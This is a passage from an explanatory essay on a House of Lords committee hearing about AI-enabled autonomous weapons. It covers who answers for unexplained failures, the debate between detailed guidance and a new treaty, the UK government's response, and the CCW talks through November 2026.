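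Suppose a drone sent to destroy tanks hits a bus. The state must first investigate, as it must with any apparent violation of IHL. If the commander intended to harm civilians, or knowingly ignored the operating instructions, the commander is responsible. If the commander used the drone properly, investigators should look for a mechanical fault, such as a loose wire. If they find none, they should check whether the software had a design error or encountered a new situation, and try to correct the problem.

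The investigators may never discover why the drone hit the bus, particularly if it relies on a neural network whose workings they cannot explain. Lubell says the weapon should then be taken out of use. A commander or army that keeps using it, knowing it has malfunctioned for unknown reasons, is accountable for doing so. The state may also be responsible, even if the investigation finds no individual to blame.

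This approach covers misuse and repeated failures well. It is weaker on the first unexplained failure, because withdrawing the drone may prevent it from hitting another bus but leaves no individual answerable for the passengers already harmed. State responsibility may not apply either, since it requires the state to have broken a rule, and an attack planned in good faith on sound information may have been lawful.

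It is also unclear how many failures should lead to withdrawal. Lord Houghton later suggested that review boards could approve systems that had proved 99.9% fail-safe in repeated tests. A weapon with that record would fail about twice in 2,000 uses. Lubell's rule appears to require its withdrawal after the first unexplained failure, but a board that had accepted the error rate might regard two failures as normal. Taddeo agreed with Lord Houghton's general approach, but said nobody yet had the criteria to make such decisions.

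Hinds's main objection was that most legal systems require intent for individual criminal responsibility, and a learning system might do something that nobody intended. This might not even be a malfunction, since the system could be successfully pursuing the goal its programmers had set. Investigators would then have no fault to repair and nobody to prosecute.

Hinds also thought it would be hard to trace a failure to a particular programmer, because many people work on the code and each may see only a small part. SIPRI had raised the possibility of deeming in advance that certain people are responsible for an autonomous weapon. Hinds left open whether this would be fair or whether military users would accept it.

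Ordinary weapons can cause the same problem. A bomb with a hidden defect may kill civilians without anyone having committed a crime. Such cases predate AI, but AI could make them more common and harder to explain.

Taddeo rejected the comparison with other tools and called AI "a form of agency", because it can act on its surroundings and learn from them. She did not want to blame the machine either, but she feared that an officer might have to take responsibility for something they neither controlled nor understood.

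Calling the weapon a tool makes clear that a human must answer for it, but does not ensure that the human could have foreseen what it would do. Lubell limited his claim to narrow AI, which performs a particular task. It is less clear how his claim would apply to a general-purpose model that worked out its own steps towards a goal a person had set.

His approach also depends on competent investigations, the subject of guidelines he had worked on with the ICRC. When the guidelines appeared, Just Security's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* explained that states had no detailed, agreed international standard to follow. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL* added that states' practices varied widely. The guidelines can help only states that are willing to investigate, because they cannot compel an investigation.

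Investigators may also find that witnesses contradict the weapon's data. Yusef feared that people on the ground would report civilian deaths while the weapon's record identified the site as a military base. The software might have run exactly as programmed and still misidentified the site.

The committee concluded that accountability cannot pass to machines. It asked the government to build meaningful human control into all its AI-enabled autonomous weapons, so that it would be clear who was accountable for their use. The government "entirely" agreed that humans must remain responsible, and said that its chain of command, rules of engagement and safety procedures already provided for this. That is close to Lubell's position, but the government did not say who would answer for a failure that nobody intended or could explain.

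## Is a new treaty needed, or detailed guidance on existing law?

Lubell thought armed forces needed detailed guidance on applying existing law, and that governments could write this guidance without making new law. Hinds wanted a treaty. Both accepted that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, so they disagreed about what to add to it and in what form.

### Lubell's case against new law

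Lubell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he tries to avoid calling for new law unless it is "absolutely imperative". He argued that anyone who calls the existing rules insufficient admits there is a gap, which states can exploit during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. He thought both Britain and its enemies might do so.

Suppose several governments propose a treaty banning a type of armed drone. A state that already uses the drone can argue that it must be legal now, since otherwise no ban would be needed. The state can then keep using the drone until the treaty comes into force, or indefinitely if it never signs.

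Lubell also doubted that there was much of a gap in the law. Existing rules forbid releasing a weapon that attacks indiscriminately, and he thought they covered most of the futuristic scenarios people raised. He saw problems when people tried to apply these general rules to the details, where "things break down".

Lubell did not expect a treaty to clarify what human involvement requires in practice. He asked the peers to imagine that the draft articles Britain and five other states had submitted that month had become law. Everyone would then have accepted a phrase like "context-appropriate human involvement". But it would still be unclear how much checking the phrase required of an analyst using SPOTTER or SQUINTER, two systems meant to help detect objects, or of a commander sending out a swarm of drones. Lubell said he could lay out 20 contexts in which the phrase might mean different things.

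The draft articles support his point. One concerned preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used in accordance with IHL, but existing law already prohibits the use of such weapons. The sponsors had said they were creating no new obligations, so a general text was to be expected. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what a more ambitious group of states would write.

Lubell's last argument was political. States have banned gas and chemical weapons, which most people find abhorrent, but armed forces are reluctant to give up anything especially useful. He therefore expected limits on particular uses of AI, but not a total ban. He also thought the CCW was unlikely to produce a binding instrument, though another forum might.

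He did concede that ethical concerns could be a valid reason for new law, which matters because the ICRC's case was partly ethical.

### What the ICRC proposed

Hinds proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and limiting the use of the rest.

One ban would cover weapons with unpredictable effects. IHL requires the user of a weapon to be able to limit its effects, and Hinds thought systems using machine learning were the most likely to make this impossible. Drone swarms might also fall under the ban. In 2023 people still piloted them remotely, but more autonomous swarms could behave in ways nobody had programmed into the individual drones.

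The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people. Hinds did not see how the user of such a weapon could comply with the rule of distinction, because a person's protection under the law can change quickly. She also had an ethical objection, which would apply even if the weapon attacked only lawful combatants.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on:

- the type of target, mainly objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles;
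- how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates;
- the situations of use, keeping the weapon to places without civilians.

A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off. Hinds said it was not enough for a weapon to deactivate itself. The radar-hunting weapon that Lubell called reliable might therefore break the ICRC's rules if its user could not call it back.

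Lord Grocott asked whether these proposals would prohibit anything already happening. Hinds said the ICRC had based its limits on existing military practice and that, judging by public information, most current air defences appeared to comply with IHL. The possible exception was loitering munitions, some of which might be attacking people. But many drones can operate either by remote control or autonomously, and the ICRC did not know which mode armies were using. Supporters of a treaty would have the same difficulty checking whether states complied with it.

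Hinds said the ICRC seldom calls for new law, for the reason Lubell had given. It did so here because, after nearly ten years of talks, CCW members still disagreed about what existing IHL required of autonomous weapons. She wanted something "specific, shared and codified". She was wary of asking the same states merely to restate the existing rules, because they might settle on wording that protected people less.

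### How well the arguments answer each other

Lubell feared advertising gaps in the law, but Lord Browne answered that the people who would exploit them already "know where they are". Hinds did not concede much of a gap. She said existing law already constrained autonomous weapons and prohibited some of them, and that new rules would reinforce it. A treaty could say the same in its preamble.

But Lubell's argument does apply to the proposed ban on targeting people. If Hinds objects to an autonomous weapon killing even a lawful combatant, she is asking for more than IHL now requires. A state that uses such weapons could cite the campaign for a ban as evidence that they are still lawful.

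Lubell's argument about vague wording is stronger against the ICRC's limits than against its bans. Limits on duration or scale would still need the explanation he wanted for each weapon and setting. A ban on targeting people is much more definite, although the drafters would have to say whether it covered weapons that attack crewed tanks. Hinds cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning the use of a particular weapon against people.

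Hinds makes a strong case that codifying is better than having each country write its own guidance. Two allied armies could each publish a careful manual and still disagree about how closely someone must supervise the same drone. But it is less clear why governments that would weaken a restatement of existing law would agree to a stronger treaty, particularly in a forum that works by consensus.

Willing states could get round this by going ahead without the others. Hinds noted that the CCW protocol on mines eventually led to a separate convention banning anti-personnel mines, and that people considered that convention effective even though some states never joined. She added that widely accepted treaty rules can become customary law, which may bind states outside the treaty.

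Anti-personnel mines are a good counterexample to Lubell's claim about useful weapons, because armies had used them for decades before a convention banned them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the convention, and in 2025 five European states that border Russia announced that they were leaving it.

Lord Hamilton doubted that Vladimir Putin would obey any new rules, and feared that British troops would be at a disadvantage. Hinds replied that Britain follows IHL whatever its enemies do. Lubell thought it was a realistic concern that some states would restrict the development of a weapon while others went ahead. Existing law is also poorly enforced in wartime, so he did not think the problem was specific to AI.

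Lord Browne worried mainly about delay. He said Parliament was about to spend most of six months or so catching up with technologies it had let into people's lives too early, and gave the Online Safety Bill as an example. He did not want to repeat this with weapons, but he thought banning them prematurely would be the worst option.

Lubell replied that law already existed for weapons. This only partly answers the comparison with the internet, because laws against threats and fraud already applied online and Parliament still decided they were not enough. If a treaty takes years, that could also be a reason to start work on it early.

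Later in the session, Lord Browne said the discussion was really about arms control. States have agreed to give up weapons that they could have used without violating IHL. If he is right, showing that existing law covers AI weapons does not settle whether states should have a treaty. Lubell responded that AI was too useful for a total ban, which is a prediction about what states will accept rather than a reason not to seek one.

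Murray suggested practical guidance, perhaps written internationally, on what to consider when developing and using AI weapons. This might reduce the differences between national manuals without waiting for a treaty, but no state would have to follow it.

### Paragraph 204 and the government's reply

In paragraph 204 of its December 2023 report, the House of Lords committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted governments to agree on what makes a system compliant with IHL, prohibit systems that don't comply, and retain "human moral agency". It asked Britain to lead the effort.

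The committee said, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, that the result could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures clarifying how international humanitarian law applies. Lubell could have supported the non-binding option if the measures were detailed enough. The committee's emphasis on moral agency was closer to Hinds's view than to Lubell's.

Lord Lisvane repeated both options when the Lords debated the report in April 2024. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2024), he also said that a key element of any agreement would be a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. A ban this specific would avoid much of the vagueness that Lubell expected from a treaty. The government had already promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons and was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same, but it did not commit to seeking a ban.

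In its written reply of February 2024, the UK Government did not directly accept or reject paragraph 204. It said IHL was an effective and "technology-agnostic" framework and that the CCW expert group was the best place to advance negotiations. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) found little new in the reply as a whole.

The government also said that in May 2023, during the talks, Britain had joined 51 other states in a statement acknowledging that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. Britain had also proposed that the expert group write an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with agreed best practice. This was the British proposal closest to what Lubell had asked for, but it was also the kind of restatement that Hinds feared would weaken the rules.

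The Earl of Minto, the defence minister, was blunter in the April debate. Computer Weekly reported that he did not support the call for a swift agreement and thought regulation would be "a gift to our adversaries". He expected states that ignore international law to use a definition to constrain the capabilities and research of responsible states.

Minto worried that new rules would restrict Britain, an argument Lubell had not made. Lubell's concern was that states would exploit an admitted gap in the law. Minto's objection is also too broad for what the committee had asked for, because non-binding measures that clarified existing law would have put few new restrictions on Britain.

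### Did the Ministry of Defence write the guidance?

The government told the committee that it would "shortly" publish *Dependable AI in Defence*, an internal rulebook for putting its ethical principles into practice. It had planned to do so in early 2024, but the ministry published the first part, a directive called JSP 936, in November of that year.

The directive is more practical than the 2022 policy. The government had described its purpose as setting out governance, accountabilities, processes and reporting mechanisms, and the directive requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. This helps establish who must ensure that human involvement is considered. But the directive does not specify what involvement an analyst, a commander or a swarm operator should have in the contexts Lubell describes.

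There may be good reasons for the lack of detail. The directive covers AI throughout defence, and a rule detailed enough for one targeting system could be useless for another. Some of the detail may be in classified orders. Lubell told the peers that a lot was going on that he was not privy to.

Britain also added autonomous weapons to the second edition of its *Voluntary Report on the Implementation of International Humanitarian Law at Domestic Level*. The government wrote the report to gather examples of how it implements IHL and to encourage dialogue with other states. The report may help outsiders understand British practice, but commanders need more specific instructions.

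Lubell was right that most of the work would remain after agreement on the wording. But the ministry did not need a treaty to write more detailed public guidance, and nearly four years after the hearing, his questions about particular systems still have no full public answer.

### The talks in Geneva

In November 2023, Britain joined other CCW members in giving their expert group a stronger mandate, according to the UK Government. The group had until 2025 to work out what an instrument should contain, without first deciding whether it would be binding. In April 2024, Minto told the Lords that Britain did not want a swift agreement.

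The group's working text of May 2025 was more specific than Lubell had predicted in its limits on targets, duration and area, which were much like those the ICRC had proposed. But it was as general as he had predicted in relying on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the phrase he had used as his example. The negotiators had added "control" without explaining what it would mean for an analyst or a swarm.

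Such a treaty would also leave out much of the targeting software that worried Lubell. Shortly before the November 2026 conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what the proposed instrument would mean for protecting civilians and meeting the challenges of algorithmic warfare.

Support for new rules was broad by then. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). There was still a majority for such an instrument, as there had been in 2023 according to Hinds.

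The conference had two timetables to consider. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the negotiations. A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, so both proposals were meant to produce a treaty.

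On 21 November the parties agreed to start developing rules, and gave experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement, but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

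The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. A month earlier, the ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) again urged governments to set rules on autonomous weapons.

Lubell predicted that the CCW was unlikely to produce a binding instrument, and so far it has not. The experts could still draft one by late 2028, more than five years after he warned the peers that new law takes a long time to make. States would then have to adopt and ratify it.

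British ministers have become somewhat more open to the idea since Minto's speech and the change of government in July 2024. In June 2025, a minister told the Commons that Britain was discussing lethal autonomy through the UN and would comply with IHL, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. In 2026, UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* reported that Baroness Helic, a Conservative, had pressed the government on international controls. She said autonomous weapons might matter as much as the arrival of nuclear arms, but were cheap and hard to contain.

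In July 2026 the government told the Lords that it was working with allies on guidelines for military AI and, "if necessary, conventions", as Westminster Brief's *Military Conflicts* records. This preference for guidelines first, and treaties only if needed, is close to Lubell's. The statement leaves open whether Britain would support a binding text on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so Britain at least did not block the November agreement.
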